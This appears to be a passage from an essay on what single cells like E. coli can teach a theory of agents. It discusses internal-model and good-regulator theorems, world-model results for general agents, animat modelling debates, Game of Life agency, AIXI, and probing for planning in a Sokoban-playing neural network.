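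It would be odd to conclude that a thermostat is a thousand times more of an agent than a bacterium. The bacterium scores low because it gets so little information about which way to go, and the thermostat scores high because it is compared with random switching, which is easy to beat. On Orseau, McGill and Legg's measure, the thermostat would probably count as a device, since its rule is hardly longer than a statement of its goal. The two measures give different results because they compare the goal with different alternatives.

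Under either measure, the same behaviour can still fit more than one goal. If an experimenter offers *E. coli* only aspartate, "seek aspartate" and "seek food" predict the same movements and get the same score from MacDermott and colleagues' formula. Offering the cell one of the attractants that Julius Adler found it can't use as food would separate them, but the result would count against "seek food", the more agent-like description. The cell swims towards the useless chemical, as the rule about its receptors predicts. *Physarum* may be a better candidate for these measures because it trades food against light and combines foods to balance its diet, so a goal would at least have several different behaviours to explain.

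## What carries over from single cells to more capable agents

Theorems are the safest results to carry over from a cell to a more capable agent, because they hold for anything that meets their assumptions. Findings about the enzymes of *E. coli*, by contrast, may apply only to *E. coli*. Several theorems concern whether an agent needs an internal model of its surroundings. "Model" means very different things in these theorems, and a bacterium easily meets the weaker definitions.

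### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, from control theory, is roughly that a system can cancel out a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a part that could generate those disturbances itself. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, because each precise version needs its own technical assumptions. Some assumption is needed to exclude systems that ignore their input and always give the same output, since they resist every disturbance without containing such a part. Sontag excludes them by requiring the output to react to sudden changes in the input. *E. coli* meets this requirement, since a jump in attractant lowers its kinase activity at once.

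The simplest disturbance is a signal that jumps to a new level and stays there. To generate any such signal, a part only has to hold its current level, as an integrator does when its input is zero. A cell whose activity always returns exactly to its resting level after such a jump must therefore contain an integrator. Yi and colleagues argued this for adaptation that survives changes in the cell's proteins, and Sontag later proved a version without that condition.

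In the two-equation model of the cell's feedback loop, the integrator is the methylation level *m*. Once activity returns to its resting level *a*₀, *m* stops changing and equals *s* + *a*₀, where *s* is the logarithm of the concentration outside. An observer could therefore calculate the concentration from *m* in a fully adapted cell. The cell's "model" is this one number, which corresponds to the concentration outside and stays the same until activity departs from *a*₀.

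The principle also shows what a better model would require. When the concentration rises at a steady rate *r*, activity settles below *a*₀, so the cell doesn't fully adapt to steady rises. To do that, it would need a second integrator, *n*:

d*m*/d*t* = *n* + *k*(*a*₀ − *a*)

d*n*/d*t* = *j*(*a*₀ − *a*)

Here *j* sets how fast *n* changes. Activity now settles at *a*₀ even during the rise, and by then *n* equals *r*. This cell would record how fast the concentration was changing, but it would gradually stop responding to a long climb towards food, so a richer internal model is not always an advantage.

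Sontag suggests that similar reasoning may apply to rhythms, with a cell's daily clock as its internal model of day and night.

It can be hard to say where in a cell the model is. According to *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025), an adapting system needs negative feedback, an incoherent feedforward motif, or both. In a motif of this kind, the input pushes the output one way by a fast path and the other way by a slow one. For example, let the output be *y* = *s* − *x*, and let *x* slowly follow the input:

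d*x*/d*t* = *s* − *x*

The output *y* is *s* − *x*, so the same equation can also be written as d*x*/d*t* = *y*, which is an integrator, even though a diagram of this circuit would have no arrow from the output back to *x*. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) describes how changes of coordinates can turn adapting feedforward circuits into integral feedback more generally. The theorem therefore guarantees that some mathematical description of the cell contains an integrator, but not that a molecule in the cell acts as one.

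An experimenter can tell the two circuits apart by damaging them. Suppose a mutation weakens the slow path by a tenth, so that *y* = *s* − 0.9*x*. If *x* follows the input, it settles at *s* and the output stays at 0.1*s*. If *x* adds up the output, the output still returns to zero. Alon and colleagues found that *E. coli*'s adaptation stayed precise when they changed the amounts of its proteins, which suggests that it does use feedback.

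Other versions of the principle make assumptions that a living cell may not meet. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine a version that assumes the controller keeps running but stops responding to what it controls once it has reached its target. They point out that a controller correcting errors in noisy conditions breaks this assumption, because it must keep reacting to the noise. The kinase activity of *E. coli* fluctuates even in still, uniform water, so its controller probably breaks the assumption too.

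This version also assumes that the controller can't influence the source of the disturbances. That is true of a cell glued to a slide while an experimenter changes the liquid around it. But a swimming cell changes the concentration it meets by moving. The internal model principle gives no reason to expect the cell to model this effect, so a cell that adapts perfectly needn't have the fuller kind of world model that predicts the effects of its own actions.

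### Good regulators and thermostats

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator and a system that together determine an outcome. They called the regulator optimal if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

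In their proof, Conant and Ashby suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then make the outcomes less varied by choosing the response with the more common outcome slightly more often. But an optimal regulator can't be improved, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it may as well use only one of them. Conant and Ashby admitted that a more complicated regulator could do equally well without being a model. They still concluded that a brain has to learn by forming models of its surroundings if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

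A participant in the 2022 exchange on LessWrong couldn't match this theorem to any control system they knew. A room thermostat compares the temperature with its setting and flips a switch. Its designers have a model of how heating works, but the thermostat itself contains no predictions or record of what the heating does.

The objection is right about thermostats, but it doesn't contradict Conant and Ashby's theorem. A thermostat switches the heating on at some temperatures and off at others, so its action is a function of the room's state, which is all they meant by a model. By the same definition, someone who keeps a room dark by leaving the shutters closed in all weathers has a model of the weather, because "closed" is a constant function of the weather.

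Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. The proof gives the regulator the state of the system directly, so it has nothing to work out. Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator really must store a model, and found four:

1. It makes the best possible decisions.
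2. Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep the early part until it acts.
3. Storing information is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
4. Later information determines which of many problems it faces, and any difference in what it believes would matter for at least one of them.

The umbrella example shows why the fourth condition matters. With the values given there, the woman should take her umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above about 22%. If the umbrella is her only decision, she can read a forecast of 30% or 80%, remember "take it" and forget the number. But if a friend might later offer her a bet on rain at any odds, she has to remember the probability itself. Wentworth proved that a regulator meeting all four conditions has to store exactly the probabilities that Bayes's rule would give it.

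*E. coli* clearly meets the second condition and may meet the third. It doesn't seem to meet the fourth, because it always faces the same decision, whether to tumble, and so needs only the equivalent of "take it".

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) extends the complaint to both theorems. Thobani argues that their definition of an internal model is so broad that it covers systems that don't use one, so the theorems can't prove that a good agent needs one.

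### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that the original theorem proves less than its title claims, and prove a different one. Their agent has an internal state that determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. An observer chooses a set of good situations, each combining a state of the agent with a state of its surroundings. The agent is a good regulator if there is some group of good situations that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it.

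Suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone, so the temperature goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on. Just before each one-degree change, the room is always at 19 or 20 degrees if the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 if it is off. An observer can treat this as what the thermostat believes about the temperature when the heating is on and when it is off.

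The beliefs also change as they should. With the heating on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20, so a minute later it should be at 20 or 21. If the reading is 21, the thermostat switches off and now "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21. This is vaguer than the reading justifies, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs that change in this way and under which its goal is always met.

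Under the theorem, even a doorstop has a model. It has one internal state, so its one belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Most systems of interest lie in between. The theorem therefore changes the question from whether a thermostat has a model to how much its model depends on what happens to it. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure for this.

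This is a fair answer to the thermostat objection, but it depends on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and how to interpret its success. Another observer may decide differently. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems, and *E. coli* tumbles at random. Virgo and colleagues say that extending the theorem to systems that involve chance isn't straightforward. Even if the extension works, it would show only that we can attribute beliefs to a bacterium, which Dennett's intentional stance already allowed.

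### General agents need world models

A stronger theorem concerns the actual workings of an agent's surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, assume the following:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The probabilities that govern the world don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
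- The agent accepts any goal from a large family. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The number δ is its failure rate.

They also assume that the agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances. They assume nothing about how it works inside.

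Richens and colleagues can use such an agent's choices alone to estimate the probability that any action in any state leads to any other state. Suppose a lever releases a pellet 70% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent the goal of either pressing a red button and then getting at most *k* pellets from ten pulls of the lever, or pressing a blue button and then getting more than *k*. The agent's first move shows which option it is pursuing. When *k* is 6, the chance of getting more than six pellets is 65%, so a perfect agent presses blue. When *k* is 7, the chance of getting at most seven is 62%, so it presses red. The experimenter concludes from the switch at seven that the lever works about seven times in ten.

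A less than perfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less exact. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that works half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, this error bound is 0.24 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Making the estimate ten times as accurate requires goals about a hundred times as deep. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one still reveals the probability to within 0.07 with goals of depth 1,001.

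Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents that broke their assumptions, trained in a random world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee was of no use, but the average error was still low and shrank with depth at the same rate.

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. To find out whether this was only a result of the method of proof, Richens and colleagues studied agents that care only about the state immediately after their next action. They proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even if it is perfect. Its choices show at most that one action is more likely to work than another, and they could be the same whether the better action worked nearly always or hardly ever. This ranking of actions is still information about the world, but it isn't enough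 to predict what will happen.

Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world is its own best model. It is a good answer for agents that can pursue many long goals, but it doesn't apply to Brooks's insect-like robots, which had only a few simple goals. Richens and colleagues also say they have shown only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

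### Why a bacterium can escape the theorem

Nobody can run the lever experiment on *E. coli*, because there is no way to give it a different goal. An experimenter can change the cell's surroundings, but the cell will still tumble less when attractant is rising. The proof works by comparing what one agent does when given many different goals, and we can observe the cell with only one.

We can learn little about an agent's world from how it pursues a single goal, because the same behaviour works in many different worlds. A cell that swims for longer while conditions improve can reach food whether the food comes from a dead leaf or a scientist's pipette, and whether each tumble turns the cell a little or a lot. If the cell behaves identically in all these worlds, it can't contain a record of which one it is in.

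The goal counts as short-range because depth is the number of steps that have to happen in order. A cell can take many minutes to climb a gradient, but "eventually reach more aspartate" is still a single step, since the cell doesn't have to do one thing first so that it can do another later.

None of this proves that *E. coli* has no world model. Evolution has presumably adapted its memory of about ten seconds to the gradients its ancestors met, so a biologist might learn something about those gradients from the length of that memory. Nakamura and Kobayashi tried something similar when they inferred the cell's turning rate from its methylation curve, but their figure was far too low. An agent with many deep goals would have had to know the rate much more accurately.

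Later work has removed some of the theorem's assumptions, but not this obstacle. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that, like bacteria, act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller family of goals is enough, though its size still grows exponentially with depth.

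In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study more realistic agents, which are good at some things and bad at others. They proved that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the present state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level across goals of every depth. They therefore test one piece of the agent's knowledge at a time, using only goals that depend on a single probability. For an action that works half the time, with goals of depth 10 and a failure rate of 10%, their limit on the error is 0.09, while the formula of Richens and colleagues gives 0.25. Testing even one piece takes a set of different goals, so the method may not suit a specialist like *E. coli*.

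The result that guarantees a world model therefore begins to apply at about the limit of what bacteria can do. An animal or a machine that can take on new tasks would be a better subject for studying how agents represent the consequences of their actions.

### What cells have not been shown to do

A participant in the 2022 exchange suggested that amoebas could be informative because of what they lack. Shmi's main critic agreed and thought this was the more likely benefit of studying them.

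The argument works like a controlled experiment, so it is weak if the things compared differ in too many ways. An amoeba lacks logical inference, but it also lacks a nervous system, eyes and tens of trillions of other cells, so comparing it with a person can't show which of these differences matters. A comparison is more informative when the cell has nearly everything an ability requires. How close cells come to this varies a good deal among the abilities that nobody has found in them.

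Learning from imagined alternatives is one of the more promising candidates for what more capable agents add to the abilities of single cells. A driver stuck in traffic can work out that another road would have been quicker and take it tomorrow, without having driven it today. *E. coli* has a memory, but only the cell's actual activity can change it, so the memory can't register a concentration the cell hasn't met. Some bacteria have a daily clock that keeps running in constant light, which shows that a process in a cell can run ahead of events without an outside signal. But the clock only tracks when dawn will come, so an agent would still need a way to represent what would happen if it acted differently.

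Cells are less useful as models of logical inference. *E. coli* performs a simple logical operation when it makes the enzymes for digesting lactose if lactose is present and glucose is scarce, but the inputs to that operation are fixed. A person who has learned that all the shops in a town close on Sundays can apply the same reasoning to libraries or to a town she has just made up. Reasoning therefore takes more than parts that compute "and" and "not", though any computer chip is a clearer example of this. People are also better subjects for studying inference because they can write down their steps.

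Whether a cell models itself depends on what counts as a model. *E. coli* can steer partly by its own energy supply, so it responds to its internal condition. Baltieri and colleagues show in one theorem that a successful controller models the whole system, including itself. But under their definition, the controller's states need only follow a simplified version of the whole system's. A person who writes a list because she knows she is forgetful has an explicit model of herself that she can use to predict what she will do. Cells are useful here mainly for testing definitions of self-modelling. A definition that includes every well-adapted bacterium misses whatever enables a person to plan around her own forgetfulness.

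Cells change themselves all the time but, as far as anyone knows, they don't plan these changes by comparing the results in advance. *E. coli* alters its receptors within seconds, and under stress some bacteria copy their DNA less accurately, which produces more mutants. Natural selection then keeps the mutants that do well. A person choosing whether to learn Spanish or the violin, by contrast, considers what each would make possible before starting. Wentworth conceded that theories based on bacteria would leave out this kind of planning, and his comparison with Newton gives no hint of how to add it.

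A cell can also act in ways that don't help it survive, as *E. coli* does when it follows a chemical it can't eat. But it hasn't adopted that goal, because the attraction comes from the shape of its receptors. People can adopt new goals, such as playing chess or collecting stamps, and the agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues receive their goal as an input, separate from everything else they know. A thermostat's goal can be changed with a dial, although somebody else has to turn it. *E. coli* has no obvious equivalent. If it is hard to change what a cell pursues without rebuilding the machinery it uses to pursue it, then keeping goals separate from that machinery may be an important feature of general agents. Biologists could look for intermediate cases, such as *Physarum*, which changes its preference for a food depending on what else it can eat.

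### What cells have and idealised agents lack

Unlike AIXI, a cell is part of the world it acts on. Its sensors are made of the same kinds of molecules as the rest of the cell and move about in the same water. *Dictyostelium* breaks down the attractant whose gradient it is following, so it can't observe its surroundings without changing them. Cells already solve, in some form, the problems Garrabrant and Demski raise about Emmy, the agent inside her world, though only for very simple tasks.

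Cells also have to maintain themselves. In good conditions, *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes, and each division splits its proteins between two cells. The cell must keep making more while it steers, which is another reason for its controller to tolerate varying amounts of protein, as Barkai and Leibler's does. The theory of idealised agents takes the agent's program as given and doesn't explain what keeps it running.

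Mathematicians have only begun to include this. Virgo and colleagues suggest defining an organism's good situations as all those in which it still exists. Survival would then be the goal, without an observer having to choose one. But they note that living things maintain their organisation as well as a few quantities such as temperature, and that describing that organisation mathematically is beyond the scope of their paper.

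The parts of a living agent can also work against one another, even inside *E. coli*. Some of these bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves separately from the main chromosome. A plasmid may code for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote. A daughter cell that fails to inherit the plasmid runs out of antidote before the poison is gone and dies or stops growing, so the plasmid persists even where the cell would do better without it. In *Dictyostelium*, about a fifth of the cells that crawl together die to form the stalk, while the rest become spores. Some mutants produce more than their share of spores when mixed with normal cells, leaving the normal cells to form more of the stalk.

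Cancer is the same problem in a larger body. The human body has tens of trillions of cells, and nearly all of them have to stop dividing when it doesn't need more. A mutant that divides when it shouldn't leaves more descendants. If its line grows 10% faster per generation than its neighbours, its numbers relative to theirs increase about 14,000-fold in a hundred generations. Natural selection within the body therefore favours cells that will eventually kill the body.

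Bodies have several defences against cancer. Most cells divide only if they receive growth signals from others. A protein called p53 can stop a cell with damaged DNA from dividing, or make it destroy itself, and immune cells kill some of the damaged cells that p53 doesn't stop. Elephants, which have far more cells than people but don't get correspondingly more cancer, have about 20 copies of the p53 gene. An animal also begins as one fertilised egg, so its cells start out with almost identical genes and have little to gain from competing. *Dictyostelium* forms its body from cells that may be unrelated, which gives cheats a better chance of spreading.

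An agent defined by a single utility function has no internal conflicts, so anyone who starts from one may never ask what holds an agent together. Wentworth asked this in his work on committees, but the committee members he and David Lorell described could make and keep agreements. Cells can't do this, and their cooperation depends instead on shared descent, signals, and killing cells that misbehave. Studying these mechanisms adds to the theory of agents, but what we learn comes mostly from groups of cells, and we would learn much less about them from a lone amoeba.

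### Levin's claim about scale

Michael Levin thinks that molecular networks, cells, tissues, animals and groups of animals all pursue goals, and that the same principles explain how they do it. Their goals differ in size. A cell manages conditions in and around itself over a short time, while a tissue can build or repair an organ. Cells achieve the larger goals by sharing signals, including electrical ones, so that each responds to the state of the whole. Levin describes cancer as a failure of this sharing, in which a cell loses contact with the other cells and goes back to pursuing small goals of its own.

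His group has some evidence for the electrical part. They gave frog embryos genes that cause tumour-like growths, and also altered the voltage across the cells' membranes by adding ion channels. Fewer growths formed when the voltage stayed close to normal, although the cells still made the harmful proteins. Signals between cells, or at least the cells' electrical state, evidently affect whether cells with such genes form growths. But a biologist could accept this result without attributing goals to the cells, by treating voltage as one more switch in a mechanism.

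Some principles hold at very different scales, such as integral feedback, which works in a bacterium and in a heating system for the same mathematical reason. That supports Levin's view up to a point, but the mathematics applies because both systems cancel a constant disturbance, whether or not either is an agent. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is a bigger problem for his view. An agent that looks only one step ahead can act perfectly without a world model, but an agent with many goals that each take many steps needs one to do even moderately well. Levin could answer that the need for a model grows gradually with the depth of the goals, as the theorem's error formula shows, so the difference is one of degree. But then studying a cell at the bottom of that scale would teach us almost nothing about how agents further up build their models.

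Cancer also shows the limits of the claim. Natural selection acts on cells and animals by the same rule but can favour opposite results, because a mutation that helps a cell multiply can kill the animal. Someone who fully understood the rule but had studied only single cells would expect bodies to break down, and biologists had to study bodies to learn why they usually don't.

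## Other simple models of agency

Whether amoebas are worth studying depends on what researchers could study instead. The main alternatives are invented animals, patterns in simulated worlds, idealised agents and small neural networks. Ideally, researchers could inspect a model's internal workings and would know its goal, and its behaviour would be complex enough to raise the questions people ask about agents. It also helps if observations of nature can prove claims about the model wrong. Biologists can inspect much of the machinery that *E. coli* uses to steer and can test claims about it in a laboratory, but they disagree about the bacterium's goal, and its behaviour is fairly simple.

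### Invented animals

In *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*, Dennett (1978) suggested that AI researchers model a whole, simpler creature instead of fragments of human ability, such as playing chess. The creature could be real, such as an iguana, or invented, such as a Martian iguana with three wheels. Researchers who invent the creature can leave out any biology that would complicate the model.

Researchers went on to build many such creatures, called animats, as robots or simulations. Barbara Webb, who builds robots that find their way to sounds as crickets do, objected to animats that weren't based on real animals. In *Animals Versus Animats*, Webb (2009) argued that an animat is a model and has to be a model of something. For it to teach biologists anything, someone must eventually claim that a real animal works the same way, and inventing an animal is a convenient way to put off testing that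 claim. Part of the reason, which Webb (2001) had already given in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, is that two systems can behave alike but work differently.

Her main example was a simulated agent by Randall Beer, which moves from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer wanted to practise on something manageable before analysing real animals, and called the exercise "mental calisthenics". He didn't claim that any animal performs this task the way his agent does.

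The philosopher William Bechtel sided with Webb. In *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, he compares inventing a mechanism when something is known about the real one to working with the good hand tied behind one's back. The inventor can still check whether the model behaves correctly, but evidence about the real mechanism would also help to test the model and might have suggested a better design.

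In *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, Husbands defended modelling invented animals with the example of Grey Walter's robot "tortoises". Around 1950 Walter built three-wheeled machines with a light sensor, a touch sensor and two artificial neurons. The machines didn't represent any particular animal, but they moved around lights and each other in surprisingly intricate ways. Most scientists then thought that complex behaviour needed many neurons. One working machine was enough to cast doubt on that, but it couldn't show how any real animal produces its behaviour.

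Husbands also described his own work on nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons release as a signal. In 2000 he and two colleagues modelled how it spreads from made-up neurons. Experimenters then got in touch about a puzzle. The nitric oxide networks they saw in real brains consisted largely of very fine fibres, even though a single fine fibre can hardly signal at all. A second model showed that many of them together produce a strong signal, and in 2008 experimenters reported evidence of this combined effect. This is a good example of a model of an invented system helping research on real brains, but it also gives Webb some support, because the model became much more useful once experimenters came with a question about real brains.

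Bullock's *In Defense of the Abstracted Animat* points out that biologists already value the Hawk–Dove game, a model that describes no particular species. Suppose pairs of animals meet over food worth 2 points. Hawks fight for it, and the loser of a fight loses 4 points through injury. Doves share with each other and retreat from hawks. In a population of doves everyone averages 1 point, but a lone hawk gets 2, so hawks spread. When two hawks meet, they average (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each, while a dove that retreats gets 0, so doves do better once hawks are common. The population settles at half of each, with everyone averaging half a point, which is less than they would get if all were doves. The model helps explain why cooperation is fragile, whatever goes on inside the animals.

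Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, added John von Neumann's self-replicating machine, which he described in lectures in the late 1940s. He showed that such a machine has to use part of its own structure in two ways, as instructions to carry out and as data to copy. Cells turned out to use DNA in both ways. Noble and de Pinedo conceded to Webb that the tests of success for speculative models are vague, and that too many animat papers merely rediscover that simple local rules can produce complex behaviour. But they thought every model trades precision, generality and realism against one another, and that Webb's preferred balance is only one of the reasonable ones.

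In *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, Seth (2009) argued that a model can be relevant to biology *because* it departs from real animals. The reply *Let Animats Live!* (2009) accepted that animats need validating but proposed other criteria for comparing them with animals.

In *Do Animat Models Always Need a Biological Target Organism?*, Wischmann (2009) distinguishes abstract models from general ones, which seems the most useful distinction in the debate. An invented creature is abstract but not necessarily general, because it has one particular set of sensors, one controller and one environment, and its principles rarely hold for other systems. Wischmann's contrasting example of a general model is Hamilton's rule, which states that evolution favors helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the two are, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c*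 is the cost to the helper. Biologists have tested the rule in bacteria, although William Hamilton didn't design it for them.

A model that copies a real animal may not generalize either. Wischmann mentions that very different settings produced almost indistinguishable activity in simulations of a small network of neurons that drives the stomach of crabs and lobsters. A detailed model of one cricket may therefore not fit another.

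The critics' best examples are the Hawk–Dove game, Hamilton's rule and von Neumann's machine. These are general arguments in mathematical form and have little in common with the three-wheeled iguana. They refute the claim that a model needs a target species to be relevant, but they don't show that inventing a creature is a good way to arrive at such an argument. Someone who wants a theory of agents in general, rather than of animals, can ignore Webb's demand that models target real animals. They still have to show that what they learn from one invented creature holds for others, and according to Wischmann almost nobody makes those comparisons.

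### Agency in the Game of Life

Some models have made-up laws of physics as well as made-up animals. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on only if exactly three are. A row of three cells becomes a column of three, then a row again, and repeats this forever. Other patterns, such as the five-cell glider, move across the grid, and engineers have combined such patterns into working computers.

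Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asked how much a small pattern could control. In the paper's example, a designer chooses the initial contents of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ corner of a 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ grid, which is 10⁻²⁰ of the area. The rest of the grid starts at random, and the designer can't see it. Flint asked whether the designer could choose the corner so that the whole grid looks roughly like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

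Flint thought one way to do it would be to build an AI in the corner that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses and acts. He also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that *any* pattern able to shape a region far larger than itself works this way. The Game of Life is attractive for a theory of agency because it has no ready-made boundary between an agent and its world. The pattern's sensors, memory and limbs would all consist of the same cells as its surroundings and obey the same rules, so it would be in Emmy's position rather than Alexei's.

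No pattern could succeed every time. The commenter Richard Kennaway pointed out that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern turned upside down, with nothing in between. The grid would then stay symmetrical forever, and a smiley face isn't symmetrical in that way. Flint therefore suggested requiring success on only, say, 99% of random starts.

Rivals that arise by chance are unlikely to be a problem. Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, gave a way to estimate how large they could be. A particular pattern of *n* cells appears at any given place with probability 1/2*ⁿ*, so a random grid with *A* places probably contains it only if *n* is less than log₂ *A*. For Flint's grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, the limit is about 199 cells. That is enough for any pattern in a 14 by 14 box, but a computer would need far more.

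The harder problem is debris. A random region soon settles into what enthusiasts call ash, a scatter of small patterns that sit still or blink. The designer's pattern would have to clear the ash before drawing anything. Cunningham tried firing gliders at it, hoping that each collision would destroy more than it created, but the debris piled up. Sensing is also difficult, because a probe that hits something unexpected creates more debris. Dave Greene, another enthusiast, later reported that experiments in October 2021 had made a reliable clearing mechanism look much more likely. He thought such a mechanism might let a very slow face-drawing machine work more than 99% of the time.

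If so, the machine might not need to be an AI. One commenter argued that ash is much the same everywhere, so a single fixed procedure for clearing it should work across the whole grid. Carrying out the procedure would take little intelligence, even though devising it might take a great deal. Flint replied that matter is also spread fairly evenly through our universe, where reshaping everything does seem to require something like an AI. The commenter answered that matter is even only at the largest scales, and that intelligence is valuable because it can deal with the variety at smaller ones, such as stars, planets and raindrops. That seems right, and it counts against looking for agency in very simple worlds, because a fixed procedure is enough when every problem is the same. This is nearly the case for a cell that meets one kind of setting.

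Judging systems by their influence also groups bacteria with people and future AIs. Flint thinks that all of these, along with trees, start small and can reshape large regions, and that a Mars rover can't. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that some members of this group are intelligent and others aren't. Nobody could get a bacterial colony to draw a face, even though it changes its surroundings enormously as it spreads through a broth.

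The Game of Life also differs from real physics in ways that matter for agents. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, noted that our physics is reversible and conserves energy. In the Game of Life, different patterns can lead to the same one, so disorder can disappear. To put its insides in order, a real cell has to take in fuel and push the disorder out as heat and waste. A theory based on the Game of Life could therefore miss one of the main reasons living agents need to eat. Cunningham suggested a reversible alternative called Critters, in which a self-copying pattern would need a source of food.

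### What idealised agents make clear

AIXI and the logical inductor are definitions, so they have no hidden workings. AIXI's definition shows exactly how beliefs and goals could combine to produce a choice. AIXI gives each program that could have produced its observations so far a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits. Suppose only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Suppose also that AIXI can take a safe action, which earns 1 if the shorter program is right, or a risky one, which earns 10 if the longer program is right, and that each earns nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are about 0.89 and 1.11, so AIXI takes the risky action. Doubling the safe action's reward would reverse the choice without changing AIXI's beliefs.

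The definition also lets us state failures precisely. Like Alexei, AIXI is outside its world, so its calculations don't represent a falling anvil as something that could smash the machinery that runs them. A bacterium doesn't represent this threat either, but it has evolved some useful reactions to damage.

Another weakness of AIXI is that its starting assumptions depend on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that a bad choice of language can make AIXI so sure that exploring leads to disaster that it never explores, and so never learns otherwise. A cell inherits its starting assumptions from ancestors that succeeded in similar surroundings. The theory of AIXI includes no comparable source of assumptions, which suggests that even an agent with unlimited computing power needs either a suitable history or a designer who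 supplies suitable assumptions.

A logical inductor can assign probabilities without knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs, which Bayes's rule assumes a reasoner already knows. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and it sets the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If it hasn't had time to calculate some distant digit of π, it should eventually give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about one in ten, assuming no program can quickly find a pattern in the digits. The theory guarantees this only in the long run and doesn't specify how long that takes.

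A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to statements across all of mathematics without acting on them, whereas *E. coli* acts on a hundredth of a bit of information per second. A theory of agents would have to connect belief and action, and neither the inductor nor AIXI explains how a system with little time should decide what to think about.

### Planning inside small networks

Unlike these models, neural networks trained on puzzles are working systems that appear to plan and whose internal workings researchers can examine. Many of the experiments use Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the level is lost.

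Doing well at such puzzles doesn't prove that a system plans the way people imagine. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested large AI models on pictures of mazes, and GPT-5.5 solved 96% of them. The models turned each picture into a grid of text and listed possible paths step by step, using thousands of words' worth of reasoning, rather than finding a route across the picture itself.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network that plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. The network had learned from rewards alone, over 250 million moves, without being given a world model or a planning procedure. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

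The researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas for extracting one piece of information from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave a given square and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later step onto a given square and, if so, in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network evidently held information about its future moves.

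Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed course after meeting an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves before acting, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

These routes could still have been a by-product, like the rhythms Jonas and Kording found in their chip. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built levels with a short and a long path to the same result, where the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long path. When the choice was how the player should walk, the network took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer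 edited. With random edits of similar size, it did so in only 28 to 34%. When the choice was how to push a box, the probe's patterns worked in 56 to 81% of cases and random edits in 4 to 32%. The plans evidently help to cause the behaviour, though the evidence is weaker for boxes than for the player's own path, especially in the first layer.

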